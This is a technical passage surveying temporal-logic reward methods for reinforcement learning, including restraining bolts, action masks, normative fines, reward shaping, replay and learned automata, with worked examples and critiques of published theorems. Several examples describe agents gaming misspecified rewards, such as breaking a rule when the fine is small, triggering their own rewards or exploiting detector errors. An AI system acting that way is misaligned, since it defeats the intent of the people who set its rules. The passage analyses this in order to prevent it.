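A restraining bolt adds rewards for temporal-logic formulas to an existing learning agent, so it suits cases where the person who wants the rule did not build the agent. For example, a laboratory may want to impose house rules on a delivery robot that it bought with its own sensors, learning program and reward for deliveries. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo and colleagues took the name from Star Wars, where owners fit such devices to droids to limit what the droids do.

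### Two sets of sensors

The learner is an MDP with states S, actions A and a reward R(s, a, s′) for moving from s to s′ by action a. The learning program starts without the transition probabilities or the reward function and has to discover both by trial and error. The bolt consists of a set of propositions and a list of pairs (φᵢ : rᵢ), in the format that Bacchus and colleagues introduced. The bolt's own sensors supply the propositions, which the learner does not perceive.

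Suppose that the delivery robot perceives only its position and whether it is carrying a parcel. The laboratory wants it to stay out of one room while an experiment is running there. The bolt can detect when an experiment begins (b) or ends (e), when the robot is in the room (x), and when the delivery is complete and the run is over (done). The rule becomes the pair

(done ∧ H ¬(x ∧ (¬e S b)) : r)

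which gives the robot a reward of r at the end of a run in which it was never in the room during an experiment. De Giacomo and colleagues write their rules in LTLf and LDLf, the future-operator logics for finite histories, but remark in a footnote that their results also hold for past-time formulas.

Before training starts, a program turns each formula into its smallest DFA. For the laboratory's rule, four states are enough because nothing follows "done": no experiment running, experiment running, rule broken, and finished with the rule intact. The last of these is the accepting state. Each step of training then goes as follows:

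1. The learner chooses an action based on its own state s and the automaton states q₁, …, qₘ.
2. The world changes. The learner's sensors give it the next state s′, and the bolt's sensors give the set ℓ′ of propositions that are now true.
3. Each automaton reads ℓ′ and moves to its next state.
4. The learner receives the new automaton states, its own reward, and rᵢ for every automaton that is now in an accepting state.
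5. The learner updates its estimates as usual, treating the automaton states as part of its state.

The robot has no sensor for experiments, so it needs the automaton states to tell a day with an experiment from a day without one. Adding these states is the only change to the learner. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Restraining bolts for Reinforcement Learning agents*, a shorter account of the same work, that one extra integer variable can hold them, whatever the rule. The same robot can therefore learn with different bolts, and the same bolt can go on different robots.

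Someone still has to write a program that decides, from the sensor readings, whether each proposition is true. *Do It for HER* treats this as a weakness of bolts and similar methods, because the programs are error-prone and hard to reuse. It instead puts the test into the formula itself. A warehouse robot's goal can then require that an object be within a certain distance, have the identifier H123 and weigh less than 10, and a general-purpose solver checks the whole condition.

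### The reduction theorem

De Giacomo and colleagues let the learner's policy depend on the full history of its own states and the automaton states, but not on the bolt's propositions. They assume that the environment is Markovian once the learner's and the bolt's sensors are combined, so each possible next pair (s′, ℓ′) has a fixed probability given the learner's state s, the true propositions ℓ and the learner's action a. Neither the learner nor the bolt needs to know these probabilities.

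Under these assumptions, the theorem states that the learner can find an optimal policy by ordinary reinforcement learning on an MDP whose states are the tuples (q₁, …, qₘ, s) and whose reward is

R(s, a, s′) + Σ { rᵢ : the next state of automaton i is accepting }

The theorem implies that the learner gains nothing by remembering earlier observations.

The proof begins with the larger MDP whose states also contain ℓ. The standard product of process and automata guarantees that this MDP is correct. The proof then removes ℓ because the next automaton state depends on the current automaton state and ℓ′, but not on ℓ. However, ℓ′ can depend on ℓ. When it does, the probabilities of what happens next can differ between two situations that look the same to the learner, so the step is invalid.

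### When hiding the propositions costs something

Hiding b and e from the robot does no harm in the laboratory if experiments begin and end at random, with a fixed probability at each step. The automaton state already indicates whether an experiment is running, and no other fact about experiments helps to predict what comes next.

The paper's own example is different. A robot serves drinks at a party and must not give alcohol to minors. Suppose half the guests are minors, the robot's own reward is 2 for serving a beer and 1 for serving a cola, and the bolt subtracts 10 for a beer served to a minor. Only the bolt's sensors can recognize a guest's age. When the robot arrives at a table, the automaton state records only whether the robot has just broken the rule, so it is the same for every guest. Always serving beer earns an average of 2 − 0.5 × 10 = −3 per guest, and always serving cola earns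 1. A robot that could perceive age would serve each guest the right drink and earn 1.5 on average.

Hiding a proposition can lower the reward, although this does not contradict the theorem, which only compares policies that don't use the hidden propositions. But the theorem is false as stated. Suppose that guests wear a badge at the door, green for adults and red for minors, and take it off before they sit down. The robot sees the badge at the door and serves the guest at the next step. All the assumptions of the theorem hold, but a policy that remembers the colour of the badge earns 1.5 per guest, while a policy that depends only on the present automaton state and the robot's present state earns at most 1.

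De Giacomo and colleagues call their assumption about the environment "quite loose" because one can always add propositions to the bolt until the combined process is Markovian. But the learner can't perceive the added propositions either, so adding them makes it more likely that something hidden from the learner affects the future.

The theorem becomes true if we also require that, for given q, s and a, the probabilities of the next q and s do not depend on the hidden propositions. The pairs (q, s) then form an MDP, and neither memory nor a view of the propositions can improve the best policy. If the condition fails, the designer can often restore it by adding a formula with a reward of 0. In the party example, the pair (m : 0), where m means that the guest at the table is a minor, has an automaton whose state shows whether m is true. The robot receives that state along with the others and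 can earn its 1.5 per guest again, but m is no longer hidden from it.

### A reward that is too small

Even where the theorem holds, it guarantees only the highest total of the learner's own rewards and the bolt's. Whether the best policy obeys the rule depends on the sizes of those rewards.

Suppose the delivery robot earns 10 for a delivery, γ = 0.9, and an experiment is running all day. The route through the room takes two steps and the route around it takes five. The next table gives the return of each route at the start.

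| Route | No bolt | Bolt with r = 3 | Bolt with r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the room, 2 steps | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Around the room, 5 steps | 5.9 | 7.7 | 8.9 |

With r = 3, the optimal policy is to drive through the experiment. The robot has learned perfectly and the bolt has worked as designed, but the reward for obeying does not make up for the delay. The detour is better only if r is above 3.72.

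De Giacomo and colleagues write that the bolt needs to know only the order of magnitude of the learner's rewards to choose its own scale, and they leave that choice outside their paper. In this example, the order of magnitude is not enough, because rewards of 3 and 5 have opposite effects. The threshold also depends on facts the bolt has no model of. If the detour took ten steps instead of five, r would have to exceed 13.2, and if a delivery earned 20, the original threshold would double.

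A designer who knows the largest reward the learner can earn can choose a penalty that is certain to be large enough, at least when actions have predictable outcomes. If the learner's own rewards lie between 0 and 10 per step and γ = 0.9, its discounted rewards from any step onward total at most 100. A penalty of more than 100 per violation then outweighs anything the learner could gain by a violation, provided it can always continue without committing another. With γ = 0.999, which De Giacomo and colleagues used in their experiments, the threshold is 10,000.

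Uncertain outcomes make this harder. If an action has only a 1 per cent chance of breaking the rule, the expected penalty is a hundredth of the stated one, so the designer would need a penalty a hundred times as large to be sure of ruling the action out. But a penalty that large can stop the robot from working at all. If every route carries a 1 per cent risk of straying into the room, a penalty of 10,000 reduces the expected reward by about 100 per trip before discounting. That is ten times the reward for a delivery, so the robot's best policy is to stay where it is.

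A restraining bolt does not guarantee that a trained agent will obey its rules. The rules are unrestricted, so they may require something the agent cannot do. De Giacomo and colleagues say this in their conclusions, although they write, when describing their implementation, that with enough training the policy will in general satisfy the bolt's specifications. The bolt also does not prevent violations during training, since the learner has to break a rule to learn that doing so reduces its reward. Verifying that a finished policy obeys the rules would require modelling how the robot's actions affect the bolt's propositions and checking the policy against that model.

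### Experiments with games and a party

De Giacomo and colleagues tested bolts in simulation on two games and a party scenario, and later on a fourth task modelled on Minecraft. The learner used Sarsa, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from the rewards that follow it. The next table gives the rules and the training times.

| Task | What the learner perceives | Rule in the bolt | Training time |
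|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout (a paddle bounces a ball to destroy bricks) | Position of the paddle; position and direction of the ball | Complete the columns of bricks from left to right | 5 minutes if the paddle can also shoot, 1 hour if not |
| Sapientino (a robot visits coloured cells on a 5 × 7 grid) | Its position and heading | Visit two, or all three, cells of each of seven colours, in a fixed order of colours | 3 minutes for two cells, 1 hour for three |
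| Cocktail party | Positions of the robot, the items and the people | One drink and one snack for each guest, no alcohol for minors | 3 minutes |
| Minecraft-like grid | Its position and heading | Ten tasks of collecting resources and using tools in order | 5 minutes for a robot that moves in any direction, 15 minutes for one that has to turn |

(The two Sapientino runs also used different robots, and the one with the harder rule had to turn before it could change direction.)

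In every task, the learner found a policy that followed the rule. At the two-guest party, it learned to make all four deliveries correctly after about one minute. The two Breakout learners used the same bolt but arrived at different policies, as expected from agents with different abilities.

These results show that the method can work, but give little evidence of how reliably it does. The experiments could not show how often learning fails, because De Giacomo and colleagues chose each task's time limit so that the learner would always find a policy that obeyed the rule. They also ended each episode as soon as the learner satisfied the formula, could no longer satisfy any formula, or ran out of moves. Ending the episode after an irreparable violation acts as an additional penalty, because the learner loses any reward it could still have received. None of the tasks offered a tempting reward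 for breaking the rule, as the short route through the laboratory does.

The tasks also differ in whether the condition from the previous section holds. In Sapientino, the colour of a cell follows from the robot's position. At the party, the guests sat in fixed places, so the robot could learn that beer at one particular table leads to trouble without knowing that the guest there is a minor. This would not have worked if the guests had changed seats. In Breakout, the condition fails. The automaton only has to record which columns are complete, and the learner can't see the bricks, so nothing it observes shows how many hits the next column still needs. The learner succeeded there even though the theorem does not apply.

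The paper's LTLf formula for Sapientino has a mistake. It is meant to require visits to two of the three cells of a colour. Its last part requires that, for at least one of the three cells, a visit to that cell is followed by a visit to another. A cell the robot has never visited meets this condition trivially, so the formula is already true one step after the robot's first visit. The learner's reported scores count two visits per colour, so the programs presumably used a correct automaton.

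### Learning the rule from an expert

Sometimes the designer can show what the agent should do but can't write it as a formula. In *Imitation Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues (2020) build the bolt from examples. An expert carries out the task several times while the bolt's sensors record which propositions are true at each step, and each recorded history is labeled good or bad. A program then looks for a small DFA that accepts all the good histories and rejects all the bad ones. This DFA replaces the formula in a bolt attached to another agent, which gets a reward when the DFA reaches an accepting state.

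Because the bolt records histories in its own propositions, the expert and the learner can have different bodies. In the Breakout experiment, the expert destroyed bricks by shooting and had no ball, while the learner could only use the ball. In the Minecraft-like task, the expert could jump to any resource, while the learner had to drive there. WhiteMech's *Transfer Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*, which documents the experiments, gives an example from Sapientino in which the history (red, green, blue) is good, while (blue) and (red, green, green) are bad.

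To find the DFA, De Giacomo and colleagues use L\*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm. L\* learns an automaton from a teacher that can answer whether a particular history is good and whether a proposed automaton is correct. The expert cannot answer these questions because it does not know the automaton, so De Giacomo and colleagues answer them from the recorded histories. They treat a history as bad only if it appears among the bad examples, and a proposed automaton as correct if it agrees with all the examples.

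Any history that nobody recorded therefore counts as good. If no bad example showed the robot visiting only green, L\* could produce an automaton that accepts this history, and the learner would earn its reward without doing the task. So the method depends on bad examples that cover the shortcuts a learner might find. In their experiments, De Giacomo and colleagues produced the labels from a formula they had written in advance, which made good coverage easier than if a human expert had supplied them. They report that the learner mastered the task in all three settings but give no figures.

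### Removing forbidden actions

If obedience matters more than reward, the designer can remove forbidden actions instead of discouraging them through rewards. *Preemptive Restraining Bolts* (Varricchione, Alechina et al., 2023) proposes this alternative to the reward-based bolt, and *Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina et al., 2024) develops it further. An action mask assigns a PLTL formula to each action, and at every step the learner can choose only actions whose formulas are true of the history so far.

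The delivery robot may enter the room only when the formula ¬(¬e S b) is true, meaning that no experiment is running. During an experiment, it has to go around, however much a delivery is worth. With the numbers above, its return is 5.9, 2.2 less than it could get by breaking the rule. The designer does not have to tune a reward to enforce the rule.

Masks use past operators because whether the agent may do something now depends on what has already happened. Varricchione and colleagues give the example of not serving a person who has already been served. For the party they write, in effect, that the robot may serve guest g a snack only if it is holding one and ¬O f_g is true, where f_g means that g has received a snack. The other reason is that a mask adds at most one yes-or-no variable for each part of its past-time formulas, while the DFA for a future formula can, in the worst case, be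 doubly exponential in the formula's length. For the party, the choice of operators makes little difference, because any method has to remember who has had a snack and who has had a drink. That gives four possibilities per guest and over a million combinations for ten guests.

Varricchione and colleagues prove that a learner restricted in this way can still find the best policy that respects the mask. Their theorem avoids the restraining bolt's problem because the learner receives the truth values of all parts of the formulas, including the individual propositions. At the party with badges, the robot would be told that the guest is a minor. The two sets of sensors remain separate, but the learner sees the readings from both that the rules refer to.

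The theorem requires that the learner always has at least one permitted action, and this is easy to get wrong. One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres. The controller can open or close a valve, must keep each setting for at least three seconds, and must never let the tank run empty or fill up. While the valve is open, the level can rise by up to 2 litres per second. Their formulas permit these actions:

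- open, if the level is at most 93 and the valve, if it is closed now, has been closed for the last three steps;
- close, if the level is at least 4 and the valve, if it is open now, has been open for the last three steps.

Suppose the controller opens the valve at a level of 93 and the level rises to 95. Now "open" is forbidden because 95 is more than 93, and "close" is forbidden because the valve has been open for only one step. If these are the only two actions, the controller has none left. The limit of 93 makes sense for opening a closed valve, since three seconds at 2 litres per second bring the level to 99, but it should not apply to a valve that is already open. Writing o for "the valve is open", the formula for "open" should be

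(o ∧ level ≤ 97) ∨ (level ≤ 93 ∧ ¬o ∧ Y ¬o ∧ Y Y ¬o)

The formula for "close" needs the same change, with a lower limit of 2 for keeping a closed valve closed. With both corrections, and a starting level not too close to either limit, the controller always has a permitted action.

In the tank example, the designer also has to do some of the physics, calculating how far the level can move in three seconds to get the numbers 93 and 4. In a related method called *shielding*, a program does this calculation from a model of the environment and a rule such as "the level is always below 100". It then permits only actions after which the rule can be kept for ever. Varricchione and colleagues show that masks can enforce the same rules as shields with less computation, since the time needed to build a shield can be doubly exponential in the length of the rule. But masks save this computation only if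 someone has worked out the right formula for each action.

A mask guarantees that the agent takes only permitted actions, but the agent can still break the rule. If an experiment begins while the delivery robot is already in the room, the robot has broken the laboratory's rule even though it was allowed to enter. A mask also cannot make an agent act. Under the party rule, each guest must get exactly one snack, and a mask can prevent the second snack but cannot make the robot serve the first. The robot needs a reward for that, either its own or one from a bolt.

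Varricchione and colleagues found that, on the party task, the robot with the mask could converge faster than the one with the reward-based bolt. They link this to an earlier hypothesis that masking helps because the learner doesn't spend time exploring useless actions.

### Fines, priorities and social norms

Masking actions does not work when rules conflict or when an agent may have to break one. In 2024 Neufeld and colleagues adapted the restraining bolt to social and legal norms by penalizing violations (see the section on badly behaved rewards). They kept LTLf, with each formula describing a way of breaking a norm. Unlike a mask, which prevents the first violation, penalties can express duties that apply only after one, such as handing over the goods once the merchant is in the dangerous area.

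Their 2024 design required trial and error to find the fines, which is especially awkward when norms conflict, and the agent had to retrain whenever a norm changed. According to the researchers' article on the website AIhub, the design also did not guarantee that an optimal policy would break the norms as rarely as possible. For instance, in the laboratory example, if the fine is too small, the optimal policy breaks the rule on every delivery.

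In their 2025 paper, Neufeld and colleagues treat each norm as a separate objective. An algorithm chooses the weights, the designer can rank norms by priority, and norms can change after training. They also prove guarantees about minimizing violations. In general, no stronger guarantee is possible, because an agent may have to choose between two violations. But if the norms always come before the task, minimizing violations can keep the agent from doing the task at all. For example, a delivery robot that strays into a forbidden room on 1 per cent of its trips, whichever route it takes, would break the fewest rules by never setting out.

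Neufeld and colleagues (2026) describe normative bolts as one of a growing number of techniques for making learning agents behave ethically. They stress that these bolts combine a precise, readable statement of the norm with a concrete way of influencing the agent. Tulcan's thesis *Built to Behave* (Technical University of Vienna, 2026) also studies how bolts can make agents comply with norms.

Treating the norm as a condition that a policy must meet also avoids weights. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) keeps the reward for the agent's task and looks for the best policy among those that satisfy a formula about probabilities, for example that with a probability of at least 0.95 the robot reaches its destination without entering the room. The designer can then state openly how much risk is acceptable, which a fine leaves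 implicit, and a robot with an unavoidable risk of 1 per cent could keep working. This approach returns to future operators, using "next" and "until" to look forward from the starting state. Its algorithm improves a policy step by step and is guaranteed to reach only a local optimum, where these steps bring no further improvement, so a quite different policy that also satisfies the formula may earn more reward.

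## How well do agents learn from rewards defined by formulas?

A planner can compute an optimal policy for the enlarged MDP without ever acting, but a learning agent has to estimate one from experience.

*Q-learning*, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q(s, u, a) of the return from taking action a in the original state s while the tracker is in state u. (The tracker is whatever records the history: a label, a set of temporal variables or an automaton.) Suppose the action earns a reward r and leads to s′ and u′. The agent then moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards a better-informed one:

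Q(s, u, a) ← Q(s, u, a) + α · (r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, u′, a′) − Q(s, u, a))

If all estimates start at 0 and every reward so far has been 0, this rule leaves the estimates at 0. The agent has no reason to prefer one action to another until it earns its first reward, which can take a long time because partly satisfying a formula brings no reward.

Suppose the hospital robot has to visit three rooms in order, written g₃ ∧ Y O(g₂ ∧ Y O g₁), and that a robot moving at random has a 1 in 10 chance of completing each stage within an episode. It earns a reward in about one episode in 1,000, or one in 100,000 if there are five rooms. Until it earns its first reward, the robot gets no sign that going to the first room was right. Researchers call such rewards *sparse*.

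### Paying for progress

One remedy is *reward shaping*, which adds extra rewards along the way. Careless extras can change what the agent should do, as the merchant that stalled to collect more reward shows. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. The designer gives each state a number, its *potential*, and pays the agent for changes in potential. With potentials Φ on the tracker states, the extra reward for a step from u to u′ is

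F(u, u′) = γ Φ(u′) − Φ(u)

For the hospital robot, let Φ be 0 before the first room, 3 after the first and 6 after the second. The episode ends with a reward of 10 at the third room, and the end has potential 0. With γ = 0.9, the robot receives:

| Step of the tracker | Reward from the formula | Extra reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the first room | 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Waits after the first room | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
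| Reaches the second room | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Waits after the second room | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Reaches the third room | 10 | −6 | 4 |

A robot that reaches the three rooms in three steps has a return of 2.7 + 0.9 × 2.4 + 0.81 × 4 = 8.1. Without shaping, its return is 0.81 × 10, which is also 8.1. The two agree because the discounted extras cancel over any run:

(γΦ(u₁) − Φ(u₀)) + γ(γΦ(u₂) − Φ(u₁)) + γ²(γΦ(u₃) − Φ(u₂)) + … = −Φ(u₀)

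Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel and leave an amount that depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's return by the same amount, and the optimal policies stay optimal. But the learner now gets a signal when it reaches the first room, which a robot acting at random does in one episode out of ten.

The guarantee also holds when the formula is badly written. If the coffee robot can earn rewards by pressing the request button itself, shaping leaves that policy optimal and may help the robot find it sooner.

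*Decision-Making with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Camacho, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed taking the potentials from the automaton of the reward formula. A later version, *Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL* (2018), gives several ways to do this. For example, the potential can rise as the automaton gets closer to an accepting state, or it can be zero wherever the formula can no longer become true and a positive constant elsewhere. Camacho, Chen and colleagues write their formulas in LTLf, but they point out that the method works for any language that translates into a DFA, including PLTL.

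Camacho and colleagues also deal with runs that stop after a fixed number of steps. In their example, a robot earns 100 for making sure that a patient takes medication after lunch, and the potential is 0 at the start, 50 after lunch and 100 after the medication. If the run stopped after lunch with no correction, the robot would keep a bonus for half a task, so they subtract the remaining potential at the last step.

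Their experiments used planners, not learners, but sparse rewards can be a problem for planners too. PROST, a leading planner at the time, uses a search method called UCT, which simulates possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. If no simulated future reaches a reward, UCT can't tell which ones are promising. In one test, the agent had to pass every course in a degree, taking prerequisites first, and it earned a reward only at the end. The potential grew with the number of courses passed and fell to zero if the agent broke the order. The next table shows how many runs out of 30 earned the reward.

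| Courses | PROST, four versions | PROST with shaping | Basic UCT | Basic UCT with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (4 years of 2) | 30, 30, 30, 30 | 30 each | 0 | 30 |
| 9 (3 years of 3) | 30, 30, 2, 27 | 30 each | 0 | 29 |
| 12 (4 years of 3) | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 30 each | 0 | 29 |
| 16 (4 years of 4) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 30 each | 0 | 30 |

The effect is very large, though the task suits the method, because every course passed is a step towards the goal.

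In a second test, an agent fought fires on a grid of nine cells for ten steps. It earned 100 at the end for each cell that had never burned for more than two steps in a row. With shaping, the PROST versions averaged between 617 and 637 out of 900, compared with 263 for an agent that did nothing. Without shaping, all four versions ran out of their 512 MB of memory. Basic UCT scored 423 without shaping and 527 with it, a smaller gain than in the course problem.

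Potentials on tracker states guide the agent only when the tracker changes state. The hospital robot's tracker changes only when the robot enters the right room, so shaping does not guide the robot through the corridors in between.

### Replaying each experience for every tracker state

A learner that knows the tracker's rules can also use each step to update its estimates for every tracker state, not only the current one. Suppose the hospital robot enters the second room before it has been to the first. The tracker does not change state and the robot earns nothing. But the robot can work out that the same step would have advanced the tracker if it had already visited the first room, and it can update its estimates for that case too. Toro Icarte and colleagues call these extra updates *counterfactual experiences*.

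If the coffee robot delivers a cup that nobody requested, it can replay the step with the tracker set to "waiting", where the same delivery earns a reward of 1. So even before anyone makes a request, it can learn how to earn the reward.

Each replayed step is an equally good sample for every tracker state, because the chance of moving from s to s′ in an NMRDP does not depend on the history. If the history also affects the transitions, replay must be restricted. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) studies processes whose transition probabilities change permanently once a certain sequence of events has occurred. A step observed before the change is not evidence about what happens after it, so it can update only tracker states from before the change.

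Replay does not help a learner that never reaches the goal. For that case, *Do It for HER* adds *hindsight experience replay*, a method from 2017. After a failed attempt, the learner treats the place where it ended up as the goal and learns from the attempt as a success. A neural network that receives the goal as an input can then generalize from these substitute goals to the real one. With formulas, this requires goals that contain numbers. The paper's specifications include conditions such as "within 0.03 of the point (a, b)", so the learner can change a and b. It cannot do this with a bare proposition such as "parked", which has no numbers.

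The experiments compare four versions of DDPG, an algorithm that trains neural networks to choose continuous actions such as steering. One is plain DDPG, one adds replay over tracker states, one adds hindsight replay, and one adds both. For each trajectory, the version with both adds two artificial ones per tracker state. In the main setting, a simulated car must drive through one or two checkpoints and then either reach a position or park in a given spot at the right angle. Each version had 20 training runs per task.

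- Plain DDPG usually lagged behind the other versions and failed completely on the two parking tasks.
- Replay over tracker states was among the best on the two tasks that end at a position, but fell behind when the goal itself was hard to find.
- The combination was the best version or close to it on all four tasks. On the hardest one, with two checkpoints and then parking, the paper describes it as the only version that learned a successful policy.

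The size of the advantage on the hardest task is unclear, because the paper shows success rates only as curves and also lists that task among those where hindsight replay alone did well. In a second setting, with a simulated robot arm, the combination learned faster on two of the three tasks, but no version was best throughout. The evidence supports the idea that one kind of replay helps with the order of the stages and the other with reaching a precise target.

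### Signals that come in degrees

Rewards can also be made less sparse by letting formulas be partly true. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* gives each proposition a value between 0 and 1, such as how close a pole is to vertical. "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "not" subtracts the value from 1. "Eventually" takes the highest value so far, and "always" takes the lowest. At every step, the agent receives the formula's value times a weight.

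The experiments compare this graded reward with a true-or-false version of the formulas and with the reward function that came with each of 12 standard test environments. Agents learned with tabular Q-learning in small grids and with PPO, a method that trains neural networks, in the control tasks. A separate score from 0 to 100 per cent measures how much of the task the agent had completed by the end of an episode. The researchers averaged this score over all of training, so a high average requires learning quickly as well as learning well. The table lists the environments by how much the graded reward gained over the true-or-false one.

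| Environment | Original reward | True or false | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1 | 4.8 | 94.8 |
| Pendulum | 74.4 | 45.0 | 72.1 |
| Bipedal Walker | 16.8 | 7.4 | 14.4 |
| Taxi | 71.2 | 46.5 | 52.8 |
| Mountain Car | 39.8 | 37.0 | 42.3 |
| Cartpole | 44.7 | 30.9 | 33.3 |
| Lunar Lander | 57.5 | 43.4 | 45.6 |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0 | 27.1 | 28.7 |
| Sokoban | 50.2 | 52.0 | 53.2 |
| Cliff Walking | 85.3 | 84.4 | 85.0 |
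| Island Navigation | 96.8 | 76.4 | 76.7 |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9 | 62.2 | 59.0 |

The gain from graded signals over true-or-false ones was enormous in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed arm, and large in Pendulum. In half the environments it was below 2.5 points. In Frozen Lake the true-or-false signal did better by about 3 points, which contradicts the paper's summary that the graded version always matches or beats it. The original reward functions beat the graded formulas in nine of the twelve environments.

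The score may also favour the graded version. In Cartpole, for instance, the score is the average of the agent's progress towards a target position and how well it balances the pole, and the graded formulas use the same two quantities.

Unlike potential-based shaping, graded rewards can change which policy is best. Suppose a robot has come 90 per cent of the way to a goal, and the last move has a 20 per cent chance of wrecking the robot and ending the run. Under a graded "eventually", staying put earns 0.9 at every step, or 9 in total at γ = 0.9. Trying the last move is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 8.1, so the robot should stay put. Under the true-or-false formula, staying put earns nothing and trying the last move is worth 7.2, so the robot should try it. A designer who only wants to guide the learner can use the degree of progress as a potential instead.

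The paper's theory also has a gap. It claims that an optimal policy needs only the original state and the monitor's state. But the monitor keeps the highest and lowest values so far in separate registers, which the paper's definition of the expanded state leaves out. Two runs can therefore reach the same expanded state and earn different rewards from then on, because one has balanced perfectly and the other has wobbled badly. Making the reward Markovian requires adding the registers to the state. They can take any value between 0 and 1, so the expanded state space is no longer finite.

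Past-time formulas can also have degrees of truth. The current value of φ S ψ is the larger of two numbers: the current value of ψ, and the smaller of φ's current value and the value of φ S ψ one step ago. One register for each "since" is enough to store the previous value, just as one bit is enough in the true-or-false case.

### When the propositions are hard to read

All these methods assume that the tracker receives the correct propositions. A robot with a camera has to infer them from pictures, and one misread picture can leave the tracker wrong for many steps. If a detector wrongly reports a request in 1 per cent of steps, the chance that the tracker shows "waiting" after 50 steps with no real request, and no delivery to reset it, is about 39 per cent.

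The effect of a false "waiting" depends on where the reward comes from. If a person or a separate system rewards the robot correctly, the error only misleads it about how much reward to expect, and the robot will learn from experience to rely less on that tracker state. If the reward comes from the same faulty detector, the robot gets a reward for the unwanted cup and may even learn to seek out whatever triggers the detector's errors.

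Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026), in *DeepDFA*, consider a learner that knows the automaton and receives correct rewards but does not know how to recognize the propositions. A neural network looks at each picture and gives a probability for each proposition, of which exactly one is true at a time. The tracker then holds probabilities as well. In the coffee example, let w be the probability that a request is outstanding. After each picture it becomes

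w′ = P(request) + P(nothing) · w

because a request makes it 1, a delivery makes it 0 and an empty step leaves it alone. If the network gives a sound picture of a request a probability of 0.7 and the robot then delivers, the predicted chance of a reward is 0.7. When the reward arrives, training adjusts the network so that it would have predicted a higher chance. The rewards thus teach the network what a request looks like, although nobody ever labels a picture.

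This works only if the rewards carry enough information. Umili and colleagues describe a task in which the agent has to visit a pickaxe, a lava cell and a door in any order. If it earns a reward only at the end, a success shows that the last picture contained one of the three items but not which one, and a failure shows nothing. They therefore also tried a *dense* reward that depends on how many steps the automaton is from its accepting state. Every new item then changes the reward. (Even so, the rewards for this task cannot teach the network which item is the pickaxe and which the door, since swapping the two names changes nothing. That is harmless until somebody reuses the network for another formula.)

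The main experiments used a small grid inspired by Minecraft, in which the agent saw either its coordinates or a 64-by-64-pixel image. Umili and colleagues compared their method with a recurrent neural network, which must learn what to remember, and with an ordinary reward machine that received the true propositions. All three used the same learning algorithm, with ten runs per setting, and rewards were scaled so that a perfect episode earned 100.

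| Reward | Tasks | True propositions | Learned propositions | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | All | 100 | Almost the same | Lower |
| Sparse | Visit items, some in order | 70 to 80, then falling | Lower | Slightly lower still |
| Sparse | The same, with forbidden items | About 0 | About 0 | Worse overall |

When rewards were dense, the learner that had to learn the propositions did almost as well as the one given perfect propositions. When rewards were sparse, even the learner with perfect propositions did badly. In tasks with forbidden items, it learned to avoid those items, which brought an immediate penalty, but not to finish the task. A correct tracker solves the memory problem, but the learner still has to find the reward.

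Umili and colleagues also tested how well their method recognizes propositions in surveillance videos of actors in a public space, without any reinforcement learning. The network had to identify whether two people were meeting, moving together or doing neither. It was trained on eight videos and tested on three. With the automaton's help, it reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the best purely neural alternative. This advantage is tentative because the scores varied a lot between runs and the comparison uses the learning rate that did best on the test videos.

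Reading errors also interfere with the other remedies. A learner that stores old steps for later reuse stores the tracker's probabilities with them, and these go out of date as the network improves. Replaying a step for every tracker state copies any error in the step's propositions into each replay. Umili and colleagues warn that this may harm learning and leave the combination to future work.

### When nobody has written the formula down

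An agent may receive rewards that depend on the past without being given the rule that defines them. For this case, Gaon and Brafman combined two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and R-max, with two algorithms that learn automata from examples. They tested all four combinations and proved that some reach an optimal policy in the limit.

The basic idea is to look for the smallest machine that explains the rewards so far. Suppose the coffee robot starts with a machine that has one state and never gives a reward. It then sees two runs:

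- {c}, {d}, with rewards 0 and 1;
- {d}, with reward 0.

No machine with one state fits both runs, because d earned 1 in one and 0 in the other. A machine with two states fits if a request moves it from "idle" to "waiting". But the runs do not show whether a rewarded delivery returns the machine to "idle" or leaves it in "waiting", where every later cup would earn a reward. If the robot wrongly assumes that the machine stays in "waiting", it will keep delivering and discover the mistake when its next cup earns 0. The opposite mistake is harder to notice, because the robot would have no reason to deliver a second cup, and only random exploration would correct it.

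Corazza and colleagues use this approach for their processes with a hidden change. In their main example, an agent on a 5 × 5 grid treats a patient whose symptoms tend to get worse until the agent has visited gene sites 1, 2, 1 and 4 in that order, with other visits allowed in between, and tend to improve afterward. They write the condition for this change with future operators, but in past-time logic it is the persistent formula O(g₄ ∧ Y O(g₁ ∧ Y O(g₂ ∧ Y O g₁))).

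The agent sees the symptoms but not whether the change has occurred. It knows that symptoms can worsen only before the change and that a spontaneous recovery is possible only after it. Whenever an episode contradicts the agent's current automaton, a solver for logical constraints finds the smallest automaton that fits all the contradictions so far. Corazza and colleagues prove that this process almost surely ends with an automaton that predicts the dynamics correctly, provided that some possible episode would contradict each wrong automaton. In experiments, the method matched a learner that knew the condition from the start, both in this problem and in one involving traffic lights. Ordinary Q-learning, which has no memory, failed to trigger the change in an average of 58 per cent of test episodes over 50 training runs.

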